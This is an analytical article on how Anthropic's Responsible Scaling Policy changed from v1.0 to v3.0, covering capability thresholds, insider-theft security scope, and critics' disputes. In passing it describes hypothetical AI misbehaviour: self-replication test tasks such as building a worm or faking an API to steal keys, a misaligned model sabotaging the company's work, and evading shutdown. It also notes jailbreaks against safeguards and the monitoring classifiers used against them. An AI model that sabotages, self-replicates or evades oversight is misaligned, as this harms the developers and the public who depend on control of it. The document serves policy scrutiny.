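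The new standard could require more than 1% for a cheap model or a rich attacker, and less in other cases. It counts as a loosening because Anthropic now decides what a realistic attacker can do. Version 2.0 still requires at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often, a detail Stein-Perlman welcomed.

### Replication, AI research and cyberattacks

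Under v1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. The test was a set of tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The policy listed five examples, including building a simple worm that spreads to poorly protected machines and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's API to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, at roughly $1,000 per attempt. It met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

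Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model reaches it by independently performing a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length. Anthropic would then test for more dangerous abilities and specify the safeguards for them in more detail. The company would "aim" to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

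Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer believed such abilities called for ASL-3. That may be right, since a model that can build a crude worm in a test is far from being able to evade a determined effort to shut it down. But the changelog doesn't include the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind.

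A new formal threshold for AI research partly fills the gap. In v1.0, the ability to do AI research autonomously was one of several guesses at what an ASL-4 model might look like. In v2.0, a model crosses the threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. Such a model needs at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic also expected to require stronger security against attacks by states and a reasoned case about the risk that the model pursues its own goals.

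A model crosses the "dramatic acceleration" threshold if two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate happen in one. Anthropic estimated that over that period the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and post-training improvements added a factor of about 3. These multiply to about 35 a year, so two years of progress is a factor of 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

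Stein-Perlman had several small concerns about this definition. One was that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms and post-training have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. He also warned that a company that waits to observe a thousandfold increase over a year will by then be moving even faster. The definition partly addresses the second concern because it also covers projected increases.

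The table counts the new threshold as a tightening because it adds a formal duty where v1.0 had only a guess. But it is much weaker as a replacement for the replication threshold, because a company that used it instead could train far more capable models before having to strengthen its safeguards.

Version 2.0 limited the formal misuse threshold to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The v1.0 threshold had covered any substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and it had named cyber threats as well as these weapons. The changelog omits the removal of cyber threats. Anthropic promised to consult experts on cyberattacks and test models for the relevant abilities, but it could run the tests after release, and no result would automatically require stronger safeguards. It argued that the same abilities might be useful for defence.

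### From listed measures to outcomes

Version 1.0 described ASL-3 safeguards in some detail. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It would also take part in a process for telling other AI companies about vulnerabilities and incidents.

The new deployment standard describes the results Anthropic must achieve. Anthropic must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, and that it would fix any breach quickly enough. It must keep records where "necessary". According to a footnote, the policy does not specify the number of hours or the pass mark for the attack tests. The rewrite also removed the duty to share information with other companies.

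The attack tests also cover fewer uses. Version 1.0 applied them to every form in which Anthropic deployed a model, but version 2.0 requires them only for systems open to general users. Anthropic can rely on vetting, access controls and monitoring for its own staff and sufficiently trusted customers. This widens an exception in version 1.0, which already allowed special access for vetted users in limited cases.

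The security changes are harder to classify as looser or tighter. The old text listed controls such as limits on queries per account and regular searches for intruders on the premises. It also required that a state could not steal the weights without significant expense. The new text is looser because it excludes states that specifically target Anthropic. But it also names the groups the defences must stop, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders, and requires plans for auditing the defences.

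Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic also expects 5–10% of employees to work on security or related areas. A LessWrong commenter noted that Anthropic had put the share at around 8% that May, so the figure did not require the company to hire anyone.

Stein-Perlman also noted in his post that v1.0 used the term "containment", which covers both a model escaping by itself and somebody stealing it, whereas v2.0 refers only to security. He added that this hardly mattered at ASL-3, since in v1.0 Anthropic did not expect models at that level to escape.

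Anthropic dropped its promise to watch for distillation attacks on ASL-2 models, in which someone sends a model large numbers of prompts and uses the answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic reasoned that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter. This loosened the policy, but the justification is sound because the policy covers only catastrophic risks.

Some of the lost detail survives in descriptions of the ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic planned to build, which it published on the day v2.0 took effect. They include four layers of defence against misuse, a rule that more than one person must approve access to the model weights, and fake weights to bait intruders. The descriptions are explicitly non-binding, so Anthropic could change them without amending the policy. Stein-Perlman liked that Anthropic shared them. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had never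 published another promised document, a fuller list of the ASL-2 security measures already in place, although the RAND report it was waiting for had come out in May.

Critics of such policies sometimes apply the "LeCun test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would keep a company safe even with someone who held his views in charge of carrying it out. According to *The current state of RSPs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody knows how to write a policy that passes without being extremely conservative. Stein-Perlman thought the new deployment standard did not pass but was acceptable, because it is hard to work out the right measures in advance.

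A commenter also complained that the new security standard was too vague. Another replied that it was clearer than the old one on the most important points, namely whom the defences must stop and how Anthropic should check them. The critic then changed their mind, agreeing that tying a company to specific measures would waste resources, since nobody yet knows which will matter most, but added that a strong version of such a commitment requires outside auditing.

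The October 2024 rewrite left more to judgement, which made the policy more dependent on the people making those judgements. A safety leader's exit after the rewrite could therefore do more damage than the same exit a year earlier.

### What Anthropic added

The Capability Report's counterpart is the Safeguards Report, in which staff argue that the protections for a dangerous model are good enough. Both reports go to the board and the Trust. Staff with ordinary clearance see summaries, and a smaller group sees nearly complete versions to raise technical concerns. Under v1.0, Anthropic had promised to share test results promptly with the board and the Trust, but had not promised a written argument that they could examine.

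Teams familiar with the work must also have a chance to criticise each report, and Anthropic must seek advice from outside experts as it develops its assessments. The weakness is that critics inside the company might not be heard until after a release. The feedback is mainly meant to improve later assessments. For "high-stakes issues", v2.0 says the two decision-makers will "likely" ask for it before they decide, but it doesn't say this about other issues.

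Two additions fit recommendations that outside researchers had made seven months earlier. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al., 2024) compared v1.0 with the UK government's guidance for AI companies. It found that v1.0 had no general rule for alerting a government to a dangerous model, and it recommended outside scrutiny of both test methods and test results at ASL-3 or sooner. Under v2.0, Anthropic must notify a US government body when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and must commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so it falls short of the scrutiny the paper recommended.

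Anthropic also strengthened protections for staff who object. They can report violations anonymously, with protection against retaliation, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to the board. Version 1.0 had promised a reporting procedure only by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. The promise about non-disparagement clauses was also new, and it lets staff reveal that such a clause exists. Stein-Perlman wished Anthropic would stop using the clauses altogether.

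The rewrite loosened the reporting requirements. Version 1.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report every quarter to both the board and the Trust on how well Anthropic was carrying out the policy. Under version 2.0, the regular compliance updates go only to the board, so the Trust, which is outside management, hears less about violations.

Version 1.0 also committed Anthropic to managing its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause training. Version 2.0 requires the company to rehearse a pause and prepare internal stakeholders for one, but drops the financial commitment. This loss may matter more than most of the technical ones, because a company that cannot afford to pause has a strong reason to conclude that it doesn't need to. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had singled out planning for a pause as something other companies should copy.

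Several critics doubted that the additions would restrain the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stein-Perlman argued that the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by those two, and called for strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently carry out such an audit, and that METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, disclaimed the role.

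A commenter from METR partly agreed, saying that the organisation had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for every large company at short notice. But the commenter considered companies' reluctance to provide access and information a bigger obstacle, and listed useful work that needed less effort, such as reviewing a test plan or placing an observer inside the company. Anthropic's defence therefore explains the lack of a full audit better than the lack of these smaller steps.

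Another commenter asked why the board or the Trust did not make the final decision, and guessed that Anthropic thought the Trust would know too little or act too slowly. The same person suggested giving the officer a three-year contract that the company could neither renew nor terminate. Version 2.0 contains nothing like this contract, which would have protected an officer who said no, the most important protection if the departure explanation is right.

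### The shortfalls under v1.0

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four cases in which it had not met the letter of the rules:

- Staff finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the example tasks for autonomous abilities without amending the policy, which one reading of v1.0 required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
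- In one field, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic resolved three of the four problems by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval to six months, stopped prescribing particular tests and dropped the buffer. It began tracking gaps systematically to address the fourth problem, the missing techniques. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in every case and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

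Doubling the interval between evaluations was out of proportion to a three-day delay, which a grace period of a week or two would have covered. The longer interval is therefore justified only if more time produces better tests. Anthropic claimed that it does, and said the three extra days had been useful.

Stein-Perlman disputed Anthropic's assurance that omitting some elicitation techniques had probably not hidden much of what the model could do. In its report on Claude 3, Anthropic had said its staff expected they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities. A member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team agreed that the shortfall had been significant, but said the model was so far below the thresholds that better techniques would not have pushed it over them. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that this risk was low, so they ended up disagreeing mainly about the wording.

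Stein-Perlman made a more serious accusation about the replaced tasks, and later withdrew it. Version 1.0 appeared to set the ASL-3 threshold at passing half of the five listed tasks. The report on Claude 3 Opus treated that score as a "yellow line", an early warning short of the real threshold. He concluded that Anthropic had misdescribed its own policy, and wrote that he would have called it a lie if the staff he spoke to had not seemed genuinely confused.

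A commenter then found in the text that the threshold applied to a class of tasks and that the five were only examples. On this reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman apologised and said he believed he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it in public.

The apology does not resolve the same commenter's other objection, that five tasks are too few to give a reliable warning. A model able to pass 60% of all such tasks would be over the threshold, but about 32% of the time it would pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen tasks and not trigger the warning. The most precise number in v1.0 was both ambiguous and unreliable, so Anthropic lost less by giving it up than it appears from the table.

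### SaferAI's verdict

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management in early October 2024, as TIME reported. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments did their own. Anthropic replaced its policy about two weeks later, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that the new version was weaker and vaguer than the old one.

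A commenter in the LessWrong thread went through this claim point by point and accepted about half of it. They agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than what it replaced and that the deployment standard was slightly weaker. They did not think the threshold for biological and similar weapons had clearly moved, or that the security standard was weaker, since both versions were quite vague. They agreed that v2.0 was vaguer overall, but denied that v1.0 had contained the precise thresholds and measures SaferAI credited it with.

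That reply describes the old text more fairly than SaferAI does, but it leaves out the buffer, the cyber threshold and the money for a pause. When those are included, SaferAI's overall judgement that the policy became weaker holds up.

SaferAI's later work cannot show how much the October 2024 rewrite weakened Anthropic's policy. In December 2025 a SaferAI team assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force by then, so any score for Anthropic also reflects revisions made after the rewrite.

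## What changed in the two revisions before Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance. Version 2.2 narrowed the group of employees from whom Anthropic must protect the model weights. No safety leader is known to have left in the months before either revision, and the head of security was still in his post when Anthropic loosened the security standard.

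| Version | Provision | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.1 | Help to state weapons programmes | No threshold | Formal threshold, expected to need ASL-4 | Tightening |
| v2.1 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-3 security, more expected | At least ASL-4 security | Tightening |
| v2.1 | Automating an entry-level researcher | At least ASL-3 security, more expected | ASL-3 security and a reasoned case about misalignment | Unclear |
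| v2.1 | Tests for the next safety level | Due before training at the current level | Thresholds reconsidered when safeguards change | Loosening |
| v2.2 | Theft by employees | Most employees in scope | Employees with access to key systems out of scope | Loosening |

### The new thresholds in v2.1

Before March 2025, the only formal weapons threshold concerned people with basic technical training. That month, Anthropic added CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which a model crosses if it substantially improves the work of a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. Under Anthropic's working definition, which concerns biology, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

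Anthropic expected a model that reached the new threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left their details to a later update. The threshold still tightened the policy, because a model that already had ASL-3 safeguards could otherwise have become far more useful to a weapons programme without crossing another formal threshold.

Anthropic also split the AI research threshold in two. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration of AI progress became AI R&D-5. A model at AI R&D-5 needs at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights against theft by states. Version 2.0 had firmly required only ASL-3 security.

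The change at AI R&D-4 is harder to classify. Anthropic now has to make a reasoned case that it has reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level, whereas in v2.0 it only expected to require one. But it no longer expects to need security against states at this threshold.

The numbering is confusing because AI R&D-4 does not lead to ASL-4. Once Anthropic has ASL-3 security in place for another reason, a model that crosses AI R&D-4 needs only the reasoned case about misalignment, with no further security or extra protection against misuse.

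### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic promised in three places in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 ahead of time. One passage said it would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, and ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". A more exact version committed it to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, which meant before it continued training a model that had triggered an ASL-3 test. The summary table of safety levels repeated that the dangerous abilities and "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 would be ready by then.

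Nobody in 2023 could describe the right safeguards for models that did not yet exist, and Anthropic compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it. Its promise to stay one level ahead let it leave the distant levels blank and still have rules ready for its next model.

Anthropic recorded in the v2.1 changelog that it had dropped the promise. It argued that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining the next level's evaluations each time would add unnecessary complexity. It said it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. The v2.0 changelog does not mention the promise, so Anthropic first publicly explained dropping it in v2.1.

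The argument about levels has some merit, because after the October 2024 rewrite a model could need stronger security without stronger protection against misuse, and the thresholds for weapons and AI research did not correspond. But Anthropic could have solved that problem by defining separate tests for each threshold, still in advance.

Under the old promise, Anthropic had to choose the tests for ASL-4 before it knew how an ASL-3 model would perform on them. Under v2.1, it adds any new thresholds and checks the model against them "in parallel" with strengthening the safeguards. It can therefore choose the tests when it already has the model, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the results influenced the choice.

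### Lovely's article and Anthropic's reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in Obsolete on the day Anthropic released Opus 4. Lovely wrote that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 although its policy did not publicly define ASL-4, and that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. He answered that the promise had been more specific, because it also covered the warning sign evaluations.

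In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee called Lovely's claim false, citing the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds. The employee said Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both and described the evaluations in the model's report. AI R&D-4 was a poor example, since it requires only ASL-3 security. The report shows that Anthropic had tests by the time of the release, but the company had promised to define them before training.

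Part of the disagreement comes from the change in vocabulary. Since October 2024, "ASL-4" has meant a set of safeguards, and Lovely was right that Anthropic had not defined those safeguards. The policy contained almost nothing about them beyond the aim of stopping theft by states. In 2023 the term also described a class of models. Anthropic published the abilities that would put a model in that class 52 days before it released Opus 4, so it kept that part of its promise but dropped the part about tests.

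Lovely's accusation that Anthropic acted "quietly" is only partly fair. The company stated the decision and its reason in the changelog at the end of the v2.1 document, and reprinted the entry in v2.2. It also discussed the change in a published redline, a PDF that marks changes to the text. But the version history on its website, which is easier to find, did not explicitly mention the dropped promise. Lovely updated his article to acknowledge the redline, and a reader pointed out the changelog in a comment.

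Anthropic therefore met its own duty to log the change, but a reader who relied on the website's summary would have missed the broken promise.

Lovely also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time, and pointed to the amendment procedure, which includes consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely was sceptical of the Trust as a check, noting that it was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, according to an earlier TIME report, yet Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

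That count does not show how many directors the Trust had chosen. The better answer to the spokesperson is that the process provides scrutiny by the company's leadership and an advisory body, but Lovely was asking about public scrutiny.

### Which employees count as a threat

Anthropic made only one substantive change in v2.2, mostly in a footnote. The ASL-3 Security Standard lists "internal employees" among the people who might steal model weights, and the footnote limits how far Anthropic must guard against them.

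In v2.1, Anthropic promised to control "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees who work for a foreign government. In v2.2, it promised to control "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The new exclusion covers many more people because an insider has to meet only one of the two conditions.

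The new footnote defines both kinds of insider by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Skill doesn't affect the classification, so a talented hacker in the sales department is a basic insider.

Suppose an engineer occasionally repairs the servers that run Claude and can request access to them for a few hours. A criminal gang offers the engineer money to copy the weights. Under v2.1, Anthropic had to guard against this, because the engineer does not work for a state and falls within "most insider risk". Under v2.2, the engineer is out of scope just because they can request access. A recruiter who takes the same bribe is in scope under both versions, but is much less likely to reach the weights.

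The old wording was also somewhat unclear. "Most" allows some exceptions, and Anthropic might have argued that these included a few engineers with unusually broad access. But it could hardly have used that word to exclude everyone with access.

It is unclear how many people this change covers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who criticised the revision on 23 May, noted that Anthropic did not explain what "systems that process model weights" included. He guessed that the change might cover anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

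Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could leave these insiders out of scope and still be highly protected against organised cybercriminals, who remain in scope. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. A defence that relies on engineers being honest may therefore also fail against a gang that has stolen an engineer's login.

He also raised a problem that affects the role of safety-minded staff. Employees can judge the company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the policy no longer covers theft by such employees, they lose a simple test of whether Anthropic is meeting its standard, and they have less ground for complaint when the answer worries them.

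### Anthropic's reasons and Greenblatt's objections

Anthropic gave a separate justification for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For weapons, it argued that the danger comes from many users getting access to a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's protections) than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk.

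Greenblatt replied that people might steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as its commercial value. The stolen copy could then spread widely, and the danger would grow as users found better ways to draw out its abilities. This is a good answer to Anthropic's point about numbers, because one dishonest employee is enough if thousands of people can then download the copy.

Anthropic's account of its safeguards also gives theft more weight than the changelog does. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that most ways a model could help with a weapon involve repeated exchanges over a long period, and that stolen weights would allow this kind of unrestricted use. Still, theft can be serious but less likely than a jailbreak, and Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters less for the novice weapons threshold.

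For AI R&D-4, Anthropic argued that the main danger is an AI system that sabotages the company's work. Such a system would already be running on Anthropic's computers, so protecting the weights from theft would not stop it.

Greenblatt thought this reason was much weaker. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher might considerably speed up AI research for whoever has it, since it is fast and cheap and may be better than people at some tasks. A hostile or less careful organisation that stole it could build more dangerous systems sooner.

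His objection is stronger because ASL-3 security must protect every model from AI R&D-4 until just before AI R&D-5, where the policy requires ASL-4. Greenblatt estimated that the policy might not require ASL-4 security until AI was making research about five times as fast. A model just below that level would be extremely valuable to steal, yet ASL-3 security would still not have to stop an engineer with access from stealing it. He proposed that Anthropic require ASL-4 security at AI R&D-4 instead.

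Anthropic's sabotage argument explains why security cannot be the only defence at AI R&D-4, but it does not show that theft would be harmless. This gap mattered little for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 to that model over concerns about biological weapons, but it mattered for later models. Greenblatt also noted that other companies had made weaker security commitments than Anthropic.

### Opus 4 and the eight days

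Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model to which it had applied ASL-3.

Anthropic described the decision as a precaution. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, but had improved on some related biology tests. The company then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection, whether or not the model turned out to need it. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests such as virus acquisition tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out.

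Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposed a looser rule on theft shortly before releasing a model that he publicly described as a possible pandemic risk. Obsolete quotes him telling TIME that, according to Anthropic's modelling, someone might be able to use the model to try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

Anthropic was also adding real protections at the time. It trained separate AI models to monitor what users asked and what Opus 4 answered, and to block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first the models covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also checked stored conversations afterwards, rewarded people who reported universal jailbreaks, and had a process for training the blocking models against newly discovered attacks.

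Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Some would hinder even the engineer whom v2.2 leaves out of scope. Anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If, for illustration, the model were one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy it, which would give the security team time to notice.

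Anthropic called the limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected them to become really effective only over time. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the policy's 5–10% range. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8%, so the share had fallen if both figures cover the same jobs. So in May 2025 Anthropic was strengthening its security in practice while weakening the policy's requirements.

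Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. If the measures it had ready met v2.2 but not v2.1, it would have been breaking its own policy until 14 May, starting when it concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. He saw no other obvious reason to lower the standard so late.

He also described several ways Anthropic could have complied. It might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep, or deleted copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect. A late security review might have found a weakness, and Anthropic then covered it with temporary measures. Or the company may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, when the looser standard already applied. Greenblatt hoped the last explanation was wrong, because it would leave at most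 eight days between the decision and the release. He thought deliberately delaying the tests until the rules changed would be particularly bad.

Anthropic's account is inconclusive. The company had started preparing early, which makes it more plausible that strong measures were already in place. But it reported that outside auditors had made important suggestions about its initial ASL-3 design, and that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Any of these might have involved employee access, though Anthropic did not say so.

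Another plausible explanation for the May timing is that Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 Security Standard for the first time, and preparing for an audit forces a company to decide what a phrase such as "most insider risk" means. But this does not explain why Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by excluding everyone who could get access.

Greenblatt's inference is reasonable but unproven. Testing it would require knowing when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 and which employees its controls could stop on that date. The company is not known to have answered the accusation directly. Greenblatt thought a temporary weakness around Opus 4 was not very dangerous in itself. He was more concerned that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's word that it was complying, although he appreciated that the company tracked and explained its changes.

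### Does the standard cover staff at cloud providers?

The footnote caused another dispute in November 2025. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by other companies, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host them too. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this broke the policy.

The ASL-3 Security Standard includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic must resist. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these cloud companies ordered such a team to steal Claude, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights, because it is extremely hard to protect a computer from people who control its building.

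Habryka considered two exceptions that might excuse Anthropic. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups that have resources comparable to a state's and can develop new kinds of attack. He doubted that this covered the cloud companies, because the theft would not require a new kind of attack and a list that included them would soon grow beyond ten. The policy also excludes sophisticated insiders, but he took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

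Jason Clinton, who had been head of security when v2.2 took effect and was now deputy, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models. He wrote that it had made no exceptions for cloud companies, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

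Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic to work on the policy, took the same position in a reply that appears to be his. He counted people at a partner company with authorised access as insiders, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI had roughly its current abilities.

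Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that one would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He regarded the scenario as unlikely but still worth covering. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless.

They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka thought Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which is a much broader category.

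Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and the standard covers partner companies separately, in a clause about third-party environments. The strongest evidence for Anthropic's reading is that the standard requires partners to have their own protections against insider threats, which implies that a partner's staff may pose such a threat.

Anthropic's defence also makes v2.2 look like a larger change than the changelog suggests. If staff and executives at cloud companies count as insiders, most of them were in scope under v2.1, and the May revision took those with access out of scope. If not, the revision did not affect them, and Anthropic must still protect the weights against an espionage team at its own cloud host.

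Karnofsky, then an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, remained unconvinced that his reading was the unusual one, but said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He added that the dispute had made him more doubtful about writing so much specific detail into the policy, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most.

### Was there an exit before either revision?

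Kaplan was Responsible Scaling Officer during both revisions, so he and Dario Amodei had to propose them. Jan Leike was still at Anthropic. Schulman had left in February 2025, but he was not a safety leader there, and neither revision loosened a duty he is known to have defended.

In v2.2, Anthropic loosened a security requirement while Clinton was still head of security. He later used the new wording to defend the company, which suggests he accepted it, although he may have argued privately for something stricter.

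The evidence for v2.1 is less complete because it is unclear who headed the RSP Team, which drafts the policy. If the team's head left and the departure went unreported, the promise about ASL-4 could have been easier to drop, although Kaplan would still have had to propose the change.

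## Does the 2026 rewrite, which followed a resignation, change the picture?

The February 2026 rewrite, v3.0, loosened the policy more than any earlier revision. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, reportedly resigned about two weeks before it took effect. Staff had already been discussing a policy of this kind for about a year, so his resignation can't have started the rewrite and at most removed someone who might have objected in the final stage.

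### What v3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the old duty to stop when safeguards were missing with two lists. The first lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second lists what Anthropic thinks all leading developers should do to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

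The two lists differ most at the higher thresholds. If a model could help an expert team make a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

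| Provision | v2.2 | v3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic must restrict the model or pause | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Loosening |
| Burden of proof | A model counts as dangerous unless staff show otherwise | Anthropic discusses whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold | Loosening |
| Help to expert weapons teams | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3, for more uses | Loosening |
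| Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, central records, alignment checks | Loosening |
| Automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a case about misalignment | No threshold | Loosening |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Loosening |
| Notice to the US government | Required above ASL-2 | No provision | Loosening |
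| Preparing for a pause | Staff must know one is possible | No provision | Loosening |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Part of the case about misalignment | Separate category with regular analysis | Tightening |
| Reports on risk | Tied to assessments of particular models | Every three to six months, including some internal models | Tightening |
| Safety goals | No public list required | Published roadmap | Tightening |
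| Outside review of the risks | Expert advice | Full public review in narrow circumstances | Tightening |
| Decisions that rely on competitors' risks | Chief executive and officer | Board and Trust must also approve | Tightening |
| Staff access to reports | Summaries for ordinary clearance | Unredacted reports for ordinary clearance | Tightening |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors adopt strong safeguards or if it has a clear lead.

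On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It voluntarily published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, v3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, along with the duty to make a case about misalignment when a model crossed it.

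### The three scenarios in Appendix A

In Appendix A, Anthropic still makes two commitments to delay a model in some circumstances. Both concern "highly capable" models, which in v3.0 means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

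If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result but won't necessarily delay anything.

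These commitments don't cover the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. If Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other and one competitor has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. It then has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model is.

Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about other companies before either commitment applies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) acknowledges that it is very hard to know how capable competitors' models are, especially those they use internally. He expects both the benefits and the drawbacks of the appendix to be small.

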